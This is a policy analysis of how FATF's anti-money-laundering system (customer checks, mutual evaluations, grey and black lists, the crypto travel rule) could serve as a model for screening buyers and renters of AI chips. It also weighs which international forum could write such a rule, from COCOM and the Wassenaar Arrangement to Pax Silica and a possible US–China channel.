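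Nine regional bodies cover most of the rest of the world. When a country joins one, it accepts the 40 Recommendations and agrees to let officials from other countries assess it against them. Taiwan, which most intergovernmental organisations exclude, belongs to the Asia/Pacific Group under the name Chinese Taipei. The United Arab Emirates belongs to the body for the Middle East and North Africa.

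In 2005, the UN Security Council urged all states to apply the FATF Recommendations. The EU writes them into laws that bind its members. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank carry out some of the country assessments using FATF's method.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that a few dozen governments write rules for the rest. FATF has made some concessions. At its June 2026 meeting, Jamaica and Nigeria took part as individual countries through a guest scheme, and the chairs of the regional bodies held the first meeting of a new strategy group (FATF, 2026). The group only gives advice, so the members still make the decisions.

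### What a bank must do with a new customer

Under Recommendation 10, the core of the standard for banks, a bank must identify a company that wants to open an account and verify its details against a reliable, independent source, such as the company register. The bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, understand what the account is for, and keep comparing the company's transactions with what the bank has learned.

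Identifying the owners usually takes the most work. FATF's text gives 25% as an example of an ownership threshold. Suppose one woman owns 40% of Larkfield, a holding company owns the other 60%, and two brothers each own half of the holding company. Each brother indirectly owns 30% of Larkfield, so the bank must identify three beneficial owners.

If five cousins each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches 25%, so the bank has to ask whether someone controls the company by other means, such as a voting agreement or a right to appoint directors. If it finds nobody, it records the most senior manager. The form is then complete, but the bank may still not know who really controls the company. Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud customers uses the same 25% figure, so providers would have the same problem.

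Knowing the purpose of an account lets the bank judge whether later transactions fit it. Larkfield says it imports coffee and expects to receive about $200,000 a month. If $3 million arrives in the second month from a company with no connection to coffee, the bank should ask why.

Under FATF's "risk-based approach", banks can check low-risk customers less thoroughly but must check high-risk ones more thoroughly, such as foreign politicians or companies with needlessly complicated ownership. The stricter checks, called enhanced due diligence, typically include asking where the customer's money came from, getting a senior manager's approval and monitoring the account more closely. For a customer making a single transaction, ordinary checks are generally required above 15,000 dollars or euros, but a bank must make them at any amount if it suspects wrongdoing.

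If the bank cannot complete the checks, it must refuse the account and consider reporting the attempt. It must also report any transaction that it suspects involves the proceeds of crime or terrorist financing. Reports go to the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses them. The bank does not need proof to make a report, and it must not tell the customer about it. It must keep its records for at least five years after the relationship ends, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

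### Separate ratings for laws and results

A government can copy the standard into its law without applying it. To detect this, FATF has used two sets of ratings since it revised its assessment method in 2013.

Assessors give each country two sets of ratings. The first covers technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the right laws, powers and institutions. Assessors rate the country on each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The second set covers effectiveness, with 11 outcomes rated as high, substantial, moderate or low. One outcome is that supervisors find and correct failings at banks, and another is that criminals cannot easily hide behind companies. A country with an excellent law on company registers could do well on the first set but badly on the second if its register is full of false names.

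The process is called a mutual evaluation because the assessors are officials from other countries, such as bank supervisors and prosecutors. They study the country's laws in advance, then spend two weeks or more there interviewing ministries, police and banks. It is up to the country to demonstrate results, such as prosecutions, confiscated assets and penalties for banks. The members then debate and adopt the draft report at a plenary, the full meeting of FATF or of the regional body. Reviewers check the report for consistency with other countries' reports before publication.

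FATF has also given bad ratings to the United States, its most powerful member. In 2016, it rated the country non-compliant with its standard on company ownership, because American states registered companies without asking who ultimately owned them. It raised the rating in 2024, after Congress created a national ownership register. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies from the register. Assessors visited the United States again in March 2026. The country has never been on either of FATF's lists, and the other members seem very unlikely to put it there.

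A new round of evaluations is under way. FATF adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025), and reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026. Each country now receives a roadmap of key actions to complete within three years.

### From evaluation to listing and removal

Countries with poor enough ratings go to a committee called the International Co-operation Review Group. In the previous round, a country could qualify in several ways, such as getting either of the two lowest ratings on at least 20 Recommendations, or on at least nine of the 11 outcomes with at least two of those outcomes rated low.

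The country then normally had a year to improve. If it fell short, the committee negotiated an action plan with it, the government made a high-level political commitment to the plan, and FATF added the country to its public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list.

Since 2024 FATF has given priority to examining its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion. It generally examines the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years to improve instead of one. A standard for computing power could similarly concentrate on the countries that host the most chips.

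Monaco recently went through the whole process. It is not a member of FATF, and its regional body is MONEYVAL, a committee of the Council of Europe.

- December 2022: MONEYVAL adopts its evaluation of Monaco. During the following year, Monaco sets up a new authority that combines its financial intelligence unit with the supervision of firms.
- June 2024: FATF judges that this is not enough and adds Monaco to the grey list. The action plan includes seeking the seizure of more criminal assets abroad, penalising firms that break the rules and giving more resources to investigating judges and prosecutors.
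- June 2026: FATF finds that Monaco has substantially completed the plan. This was only a preliminary pass, as Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, explained, because assessors still had to visit and check that the reforms were working.
- October 2026: Monaco is still listed in the middle of the month, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removes it at the plenary that ends on 30 October, as reported by Brodie (2026), in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*.

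Monaco therefore spent 28 months on the list and left it nearly four years after its evaluation. FATF removed three other jurisdictions at the same meeting. Côte d'Ivoire had been on the list for two years, Bulgaria for three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four, according to the Taiwanese news report *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (品傳媒, 2026).

This pace would be slow for computing. MONEYVAL adopted its report less than a month after ChatGPT was released. A country that took four years to fix its screening of cloud customers could host several generations of AI chips in that time.

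### The lists as they now stand

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June 2026. After the four removals in October, 18 remain on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

The list of high-risk jurisdictions "subject to a call for action", usually called the black list, consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A country on the grey list can move to the black list if it makes too little progress.

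The two lists are meant to have different effects. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, FATF does not require stricter checks on customers from grey-listed countries. It asks governments and firms to consider its findings when they assess risk, and not to cut off whole classes of customers. It calls for enhanced due diligence for Myanmar and countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. For example, countries should close any branches of North Korean banks on their territory and end their own banks' relationships with North Korean banks.

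National laws give the lists legal force. The UK's rules refer directly to FATF's black list, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains. British firms must apply enhanced checks to every customer established in a listed country, including existing customers, and must check the list themselves after each plenary. When FATF changes the list, British firms' duties therefore change without a vote in Parliament.

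Governments can also go further than FATF asks, or change their minds. Until 30 June 2026, the UK required enhanced checks for grey-listed countries too. In 2025, the EU added Monaco to its own list of high-risk countries, which obliged European banks to apply stricter checks there although FATF had not asked for them.

FATF does not always enforce its deadlines. In November 2025, Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2025) relayed a warning that FATF would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if the country made no further progress by February 2026. In October 2026, Myanmar was still subject only to enhanced due diligence, and the deadline had moved to February 2027. Vietnam missed all the remaining deadlines in its action plan in May 2025, according to 品傳媒, and FATF is now threatening unspecified "next steps" there too.

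### The extension to cryptocurrency firms

By 2018, criminals could move large sums through cryptocurrency exchanges, many of which were unlicensed and unsupervised. FATF brought these exchanges under its existing standard by amending Recommendation 15, on new technologies, in October 2018 and publishing detailed requirements in June 2019.

Countries had to license or register cryptocurrency firms, supervise them and make them follow much the same customer rules as banks. The threshold for checks on one-off transactions was 1,000 dollars or euros, lower than for banks. Countries could instead ban such firms, provided they enforced the ban.

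The hardest requirement was the travel rule, which FATF adapted from its rule on bank transfers. Suppose Ana uses an exchange in Lisbon to send cryptocurrency to Ben's account at an exchange abroad. Ana's exchange must collect her name, account number and an identifying detail such as her address, as well as Ben's name and account number. It must send this information to Ben's exchange at the time of the transfer. Both exchanges must keep the data and check the names against sanctions lists.

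A blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers, normally shows only account addresses, so the exchanges had to build separate systems for sending the names. The travel rule also comes into force in different countries at different times, which FATF calls the "sunrise issue". If Ben's country has no travel rule, his exchange may have no system for receiving the data and no duty to protect it. Ana's exchange then has to choose between losing business and sending money to a firm that it cannot properly check.

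In the latest count, published in July 2026, FATF (2026) announced in a press release that 83% of the jurisdictions surveyed had passed travel rule laws, up from 73% a year earlier. The underlying report, FATF (2026), gives the count as 91 of 109 jurisdictions. The 109 exclude jurisdictions that prohibit cryptocurrency firms outright or have not decided how to treat them, as well as the 58 that did not answer the survey. The 91 make up 44% of all 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network.

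| Measure, 2026 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| In FATF's network | 205 |
| Answered the survey | 147 |
| Have passed a travel rule law | 91 |
| Have also taken supervisory or enforcement action on it | 36 |
| Assessed on Recommendation 15 as a whole | 149 |
| Of these, compliant or largely compliant | 52 |

The survey answers come from the governments themselves. Assessors' ratings are a better guide, and they are less flattering: only 52 of the 149 jurisdictions assessed, or 35%, were compliant or largely compliant with the cryptocurrency standard. Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law, 55 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action focused on it. (The report's summary says "almost half", but these figures give 60%.)

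Progress was also slow at first. In 2023, four years after FATF published the details, 35 surveyed jurisdictions had a travel rule law. The number rose to 65 in 2024 and 85 in 2025. FATF already had regional bodies, trained assessors and national supervisors in place when it began. A new organisation for computing power would have to create or borrow all of these, so seven years may be an optimistic estimate of how long it would need.

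Counting jurisdictions makes the coverage look worse than it is. FATF says that the jurisdictions with significant cryptocurrency activity make up about 97% of the global market, so most transactions are covered if those jurisdictions apply the rules well. But criminals seek out whatever is left uncovered. One financial group in Cambodia laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025 for organised fraudsters and North Korean hackers.

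In October 2026, FATF decided to begin targeted reviews of jurisdictions with significant cryptocurrency activity. It plans to publish the results in June and October 2027 but has not yet named the jurisdictions.

Three gaps in the cryptocurrency standard have close parallels in computing:

- Firms abroad. FATF requires a country to license firms created or located there. Only 39 of the 114 jurisdictions that answered this question also cover some firms that serve their residents from elsewhere. A cloud provider can serve foreign customers just as easily.
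- Customers who need no firm. People can hold cryptocurrency in their own "unhosted" wallets and pay each other directly, with no exchange to check them. A company that owns its chips is in a similar position after the sale, since no provider sees what it does with them.
- Bans. The 33 jurisdictions that wholly or partly prohibit cryptocurrency firms have had trouble finding and stopping illegal ones. Assessors have rated only six of them largely compliant. A country that simply banned rentals to certain customers would still need to find out who its providers' customers were.

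### Where banks and compute providers differ

The duties transfer fairly well to compute providers. Tracing Larkfield's owners is no easier or harder when it rents chips than when it opens a bank account, and a compute provider can use the same registers as a bank. Compute differs from banking in what the provider can see, what governments agree on, and what happens to those who refuse to cooperate.

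A Vietnamese bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually needs an account at a correspondent bank, a larger bank, often in New York, that makes payments on its behalf. The correspondent has to satisfy its own regulator. Because Vietnam is on FATF's grey list, the correspondent may demand more paperwork, charge more or close the account, although FATF has ordered none of this. Much of the pressure on a listed country therefore comes from private firms protecting themselves.

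A compute provider has no such link. It can serve customers without another provider's help as long as it has chips, electricity and an internet connection. If an international body put its country on a list, Amazon and Microsoft could not shut down the provider's machines by refusing to deal with it.

A cloud provider does depend on whoever sells it new chips. So few companies design and make advanced chips that governments have, in one respect, a stronger hold over providers than over banks. But this works only when the provider wants to buy. A bank cut off from dollar payments is in trouble within days, while a provider cut off from Nvidia can keep renting out its existing chips for years. Providers that rent capacity to a large American cloud company or borrow from international banks would feel the pressure sooner, but one with local funding and local customers might be barely affected.

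Banks also have more information to work with than compute providers do. They see the amount, the sender and the recipient of every payment, and after decades of prosecutions they have a good idea of what laundering looks like. A compute provider generally cannot see what a customer's model is for and has few known cases to learn from, so many providers would not know what to report if they were required to report suspicious customers now.

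The largest difference is political. Almost every government makes drug trafficking, fraud and terrorism crimes, so even rivals can agree on the core of what counts as money laundering. The United States and China both belong to FATF. Governments have no similar agreement on keeping AI chips from companies with a Chinese parent, which is the purpose of most current American rules, and China would not join a body to enforce it. The parallel with FATF is much closer for screening against terrorists and criminals, or for reporting very large training runs.

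FATF decides by consensus, so even it struggles when powerful states disagree over an issue. Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to put Russia on its black list, but FATF has only suspended Russia's membership.

The table sets the parts of FATF's system beside their possible counterparts.

| Part of FATF's system | Possible counterpart for chips and cloud | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Small founding group | States that design, make or host most advanced AI chips | Partly. Taiwan is essential to chips but is not a member of FATF, and China is a member but the main target of chip controls |
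| 40 Recommendations, without a treaty | A short rule that each state writes into its own law | Yes for the legal form. States agree much less on what they want to prevent |
| Nine regional bodies | Regional groups for states outside the founding group | Partly. Far fewer countries host large numbers of chips, so the network could be smaller |
| Identity and beneficial ownership checks | The same checks on chip buyers and cloud customers | Yes, with the same weakness where ownership registers are poor |
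| Purpose of the account and monitoring | Stated use of the computing, compared with actual usage | Weakly for rentals, because providers see quantities but rarely content. It fails for chips after a sale |
| Stricter checks for higher risk | Full checks for large customers and those with unclear ownership | Yes, but size says little about a small customer with dangerous aims |
| Suspicious-transaction reports | Reports on suspicious orders or usage to a national office | Partly. Providers have few past cases to show them what is suspicious |
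| Travel rule | Details of the owner and user that accompany each resale of chips or subletting of computing | Partly. It works between firms that follow the rule, and fails when a reseller conceals the next buyer |
| Licences and supervisors | A register of compute providers and an agency to inspect them | Not yet. Most countries have neither, though they have begun to build them for cryptocurrency |
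| Mutual evaluation | Visits by foreign officials, with separate ratings for laws and results | Yes for laws. Results are harder to rate, and states may resist showing rivals their data centres |
| Grey and black lists | Public lists of countries with weak screening | It fails at the main point of pressure. Providers do not depend on one another as banks do, so a list would have to affect the supply of new chips |

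## Choosing a forum and its first members

Some group of governments has to write a common rule on customer screening, and the choice of group strongly affects what the rule can require. FATF grew out of a G7 summit whose members broadly agreed on what they wanted, but the governments worried about AI chips have differing goals. They could work through several existing or proposed groups, which differ in how they make decisions, how much chip supply and cloud capacity their members control, whether their decisions are binding, and what they have achieved so far.

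### COCOM and its veto

The closest precedent for keeping technology from a rival is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, which the United States and its allies ran during the Cold War. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty. Its members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each wrote the lists into its own export law.

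A COCOM member that wanted to sell a listed machine to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others, and a single objection could stop the sale. No export control group today gives its members this veto. COCOM's members accepted it because they agreed on who the adversary was and most of them depended on American military protection. They still argued over the lists, which European exporters generally wanted to shorten.

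COCOM countries also screened buyers, using a method that would suit chip sales. A West German company that wanted a controlled American machine asked its own government for an import certificate and promised not to send the machine on without permission. The American seller used the certificate to get an export licence. After the machine arrived, German customs could certify the delivery. The buyer's own government therefore vouched for the buyer, and was in the best position to check it and punish it for lying.

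COCOM had no inspectors of its own, so a member government could have the same rules as the others and still let banned exports through by failing to check them carefully. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. It told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler model. An employee of a trading firm involved in the deal wrote to COCOM about the sale in 1985, and the ministry questioned Toshiba Machine but accepted its denial. Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after the United States had pressed the case.

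COCOM closed in March 1994, because its members no longer had a Soviet bloc to keep technology from.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement has no rule on AI chips

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, is much looser. Its founding text says that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and Russia was among the founders. The members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to allow a sale. If Japan refuses to sell a buyer one of the more sensitive items, and Italy approves essentially the same sale within three years, Italy has to tell the other members within 60 days, but it doesn't have to stop the sale.

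The Wassenaar Arrangement was still able to add chip controls before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 its members agreed to control software for designing a new generation of transistors, along with two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond. They do not appear to have agreed on any measure for AI chips comparable to total processing performance (TPP), or on any rule about remote access. Since 2022 Russia has had both the power and a strong motive to block additions to the control list, and the Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member.

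Removing Russia would not be enough to make the Wassenaar Arrangement a suitable forum. Taiwan is not a member, and neither are Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which host many of the relevant data centres. A rule aimed at Chinese customers would also be hard to reconcile with the arrangement's founding promise not to target any state or group of states.

Governments that wanted faster results have gone round Wassenaar:

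- In 2022 nearly 40 governments, including Taiwan's, introduced similar export controls on Russia. The United States, the EU, Japan and the UK later published a joint list of the goods that Russia's arms industry most needed, sorted by customs code, with computer chips at the top.
- In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands changed their national rules within the year.
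- In September 2024 the United States put new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, but waived the licence for countries that had adopted equivalent controls.
- In 2025 the EU added items to its own list that some members of the international groups had kept off theirs.

The governments in each coalition bound companies by changing their own laws at about the same time, without needing an organisation or a treaty. But these coalitions dealt with goods, and none required anyone to check cloud customers. The coalition against Russia also shows that trade through non-members can undermine controls, since restricted chips kept reaching Russian factories through traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and other places outside the coalition.

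### Pax Silica before November 2026

The most active coalition on AI supply chains is now Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that began on 12 December 2025. Representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the UK signed its founding declaration with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, according to an event page from the Hudson Institute, a US think tank (*Pax Silica*, 2026).

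That first declaration dealt more with suppliers than with customers. The version on the Lithuanian government's website supports "reducing excessive dependencies" and using private companies' money and skills to make supply chains more secure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers nonetheless saw the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain, which means holding back parts and machines that nobody else makes. The State Department has consistently presented Pax Silica as more about AI than semiconductors.

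Ten more countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at a second summit on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The EU joined the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members, counting the EU, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica. Taiwan is not on that list, although it expressed support for the initiative in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026.

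At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A duty to investigate cloud customers is a regulation, and a fairly burdensome one for small providers. A government that signed both declarations could still support such a duty, but would probably have to present it as a security measure.

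### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign that week. Chinese state media still counted ten signatories on 25 November.

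The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into a partnership with "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The declaration names two kinds of assets to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which relays the department's account:

- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. They include technologies whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring a significant military or intelligence advantage.
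- Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, energy networks, communications, information technology and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence or control". This plainly covers smuggled servers, but rentals are harder to classify because a customer who rents a chip neither steals nor acquires it. A government that wanted to control remote access could call it undue access to sensitive technology, or to the data centre as infrastructure. Another signatory could interpret the same wording as requiring no change, because it refers to each country's own policies, many of which do not cover rentals.

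Five proposed working groups are meant to turn the text into practical cooperation. They would cover innovation policy; the adoption of AI in important industries; supply chains; "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs; and security and resilience. Customer screening is not the named subject of any group, but it would fit best in the one on security and resilience. That group could usefully start by agreeing on whether a cloud rental can count as undue access.

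The declaration is not binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that it creates no trade bans and no legal obligations comparable to a treaty's. Any specific measure depends on later decisions by the participants. Funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

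One project comes close to screening. In August the department invited bids to build a cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, starting in Panama, and offered up to $50 million. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, compare manifests with customs declarations and use AI to pick out risky cargo. Approved shippers would get faster processing. Applicants had eight days to apply, and Bureaucracy Times had found no sign of an award by 17 November. The system might catch servers being shipped to a forbidden buyer, but it couldn't catch that buyer renting servers, because no cargo would be shipped to the buyer.

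Singapore's experience raises doubts about how much a country gains by signing Pax Silica. It was a founding signatory in December 2025 and signed again on 15 November 2026. Four days later, the US rule on remote access took effect, and Singapore became one of the five countries to which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips. The other four, which were not members of Pax Silica in June, might reasonably question what they would gain by joining.

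China objected at once. On 16 November its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive small circles, 金融界 reported. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose customers for the members' own companies. The declaration does not name China, but its passages on economic coercion and non-market practices almost certainly refer to it.

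The complaint about cost should be taken seriously, because data-centre operators in the Gulf and South-East Asia have Chinese customers. The complaint about exclusion is weaker, since China has its own export controls and has not offered to screen foreign customers under a shared rule.

### Proposals for a new body

Other plans would create a dedicated institution. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and another think tank held workshops on how banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity and other fields had developed their standards. The banking session drew attention to how FATF uses public lists to push countries to act. The resulting report, *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), recommended that the United States start talks in the G7 about an equivalent of FATF for AI.

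The recommendation concerns AI in general, and a body for customer screening would have a much narrower job. The G7 decides by consensus and has no permanent staff. In 2023 it adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The United States takes over the chair in 2027, so it could put screening on the agenda. The G7's main shortcoming is that its members don't include Taiwan, South Korea (whose companies make most of the memory for AI chips), or most of the countries where a refused customer would look for another provider.

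*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a larger body, the International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would apply minimum standards to the firms in their countries, and the organisation would check that the regulators did so. Governments with leading AI developers might accept this more easily than international inspectors, who could take trade secrets. A country without the staff to monitor its own firms could ask the organisation to do it.

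Certified countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would stop importing goods whose supply chains used AI from those countries, and could also stop exporting chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Suppose that Orrin Systems, the invented company that failed an American server maker's checks, rents its chips in a country that then loses its certificate. A certified country that kept selling chips there would risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rule only by acting together. In most sanctions regimes, by contrast, a government that wants to keep trading can decline to join.

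The import restriction looks impractical for customer screening. It is unclear whether a car would count as embodying AI from an uncertified country if the carmaker's accountants had used a chatbot from there, and customs officers would have no way to find out. The restriction on chip exports is much easier to apply, because few companies make the chips. Even so, it would punish a careful provider for its government's failings, just as grey-listing can hurt a well-run bank.

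Trager and colleagues think a small group may have to start the system and add others later. They also suggest registering the owners of specialised AI hardware and giving each piece a unique identifier, which would help sellers or inspectors trace chips after resale. They wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but more than three years after they wrote, no such body exists.

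A newer and far more ambitious plan is the draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI too soon. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing used in training, tracked AI chips and monitored any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Screening customers would be a small part of this. A government that accepted these limits would need to know who was using almost every AI data centre, whatever the customer's nationality. Most governments are far from agreeing to that, but this form of compute governance cannot work without China.

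### The forums compared

The shares in the table come from Epoch AI's country figures for May 2025, which count machines by where they are.

| Forum | How it decides | Members' hold on chips and cloud | Legal force | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1950–1994 | Unanimity, with a veto over individual sales | Most Western suppliers of advanced technology in its day | National laws, without a treaty | Four decades of common lists, with serious leaks |
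| Wassenaar Arrangement | Consensus, including Russia | At least three-quarters of clusters; not Taiwan or the main hosts in South-East Asia | Each member applies the lists at its discretion | No AI chip threshold and no rule on rentals |
| Matching national controls | Each government passes its own law | Varies; strong where the suppliers take part | Binding on companies in each country | Fast on goods, untried on rentals |
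| Pax Silica | Governments sign the texts they support | At least three-quarters of clusters and most key suppliers except Taiwan | Political declarations | Quick growth, but no common screening rule |
| G7 counterpart of FATF | Probably consensus | At least three-quarters of clusters; not Taiwan or South Korea | Probably recommendations that members write into law | Proposal only |
| Certification body | A board drawn from states with and without leading AI developers, plus experts | Depends on who joins | National laws and trade restrictions | Proposal only |
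| US–China channel | Both governments must agree | About 90% of clusters | None so far | Talks, with no published commitment on chips |

### Suppliers or hosts first

An obvious founding group would be the places that supply the chips. The United States designs them, Taiwan makes them, South Korea provides memory, Japan provides materials and equipment, and the Netherlands provides lithography machines. Together they could cut off almost any buyer of leading chips.

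American export law already covers most of what companies in the supplier countries sell for AI, so a supplier country's signature would change less than it seems. The gaps are in the laws of the countries that host the data centres. A duty to identify customers' owners would do more good in Malaysia than in Japan, because fewer customers refused elsewhere would probably turn to Japan.

A founding group of suppliers and a few large hosts, perhaps Malaysia, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates, would therefore be better than suppliers alone. It would still be small enough to negotiate. The hosts would know what their providers can realistically check, and would be less likely to dismiss the result as an American rule that other countries had merely signed. But the text would be weaker. India has long resisted aligning with either Washington or Beijing, and Malaysia wants Chinese investment,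 so neither is likely to sign a rule that treats every Chinese parent company as a danger.

### The case for leaving China out

If the aim is to deny computing power to the Chinese military, China cannot help write the rule. A group without China can move quickly because its members already agree on that aim. Japan and the Netherlands changed their export controls on chipmaking equipment within months of reaching an understanding with the United States, while the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, still has no threshold for AI chips.

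Members of a club can also share secret intelligence. Screening for this purpose depends on knowing which trading companies are fronts, and intelligence agencies would not share those names with a body that included China. The club's members would also control enough of the supply for others to take it seriously.

Such a club would leave much undone. A ransomware gang that fails a check in Virginia can try a provider in Shanghai. Chinese law requires that provider to verify the gang's identity, but nothing obliges it to tell anyone abroad what it finds. Governments that wanted early notice of huge training runs would get no notice of those in China. The more openly the club is meant to hold China back, the harder it is for a country that trades with both sides to join, even if that country is willing to screen customers for terrorists.

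### The case for bringing China in

China has joined restrictive groups when it shared the concerns that led to them. It belongs to FATF, and in 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members limit exports that could help others build nuclear weapons. In 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. China has its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it already requires cloud providers to check customers' identities.

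The Nuclear Suppliers Group also shows the risk of admitting China. After joining, China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan and argued that a deal from before its membership covered them. Other members disagreed but could not stop it. In a compute body that decided by consensus, China could likewise interpret its duties loosely, and it could block any rule that singled out its companies.

FATF requires both American and Chinese banks to identify the owners of a new customer, but governments do not have to agree on every person a bank must turn away. A compute standard could avoid part of the problem in the same way. All members would require providers to identify customers, keep records and look for signs of criminal use, but each member would keep its own list of customers to refuse.

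Identifying customers reliably also makes it easier to deny some of them access. Once a provider in Singapore can trace Orrin Systems to its parent company, it can refuse Orrin under American rules. China might therefore support checks on the identity of account holders but resist checks on who ultimately owns a company. It has accepted ownership checks in banking, where they also help the United States enforce sanctions, but its banks needed to join that system to do business abroad, and its cloud companies have no comparable need.

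Even the narrower version would be somewhat useful to both governments, because it would include identity checks, a ban on serving known terrorist groups and a way to warn other countries about criminal customers. But countries might then treat the joint standard as sufficient and see no reason to adopt the ownership test that the United States wants.

A standard against shared dangers would also carry little weight unless the United States or China joined, since all other countries together had only about a tenth of AI cluster performance in 2025. In November 2026 the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on Government.nl. It calls the risks of frontier models inherently global and says no state or company can manage them alone. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies joined a related Paris Call, but the United States and China did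 not.

A forum open to every country would at least bring in the host countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a large 2026 meeting on AI governance that followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only contributor group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments might therefore join a screening body mainly to get help building their own AI industries. The United States sent working-level officials to the meeting, which does not suggest that it wants such a forum to write rules for American companies.

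### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The two governments have begun to talk directly. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China spoke in its account of keeping AI "always under human control".

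US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower commitment about nuclear weapons.

None of these accounts mentions chip buyers or cloud customers, but the incident channel could still help with screening. If a criminal group launched a cyberattack from rented chips in both countries, an American official could use the channel to ask for the Chinese customer's identity and offer the same information in return. If that worked a few times, the two governments would have a practical reason to agree on which records providers should keep. But Washington is also trying to deny China access to AI chips. In November, the month of the Shenzhen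 talks, it signed the San Francisco Declaration and tightened its rule on remote access for Chinese companies.

### Conditions that favour each forum

Matching national controls are probably the best way to deny China chips and rentals, provided that a few important host countries are willing to pass laws. These controls bind companies, require no new organisation and have produced results before. Pax Silica could prepare the common text if its security group got a clear mandate to cover rentals, and if members that adopted the text got easier access to chips. Without such a benefit, other host countries would have little reason to follow, given how Singapore has been treated.

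The Wassenaar Arrangement is worth using if Russia stops blocking new controls, or if members can present an AI chip measure as a technical update. Many countries outside it copy its control list, so a change to the list would spread widely. In any case, the arrangement would suit chip sales much better than cloud rentals.

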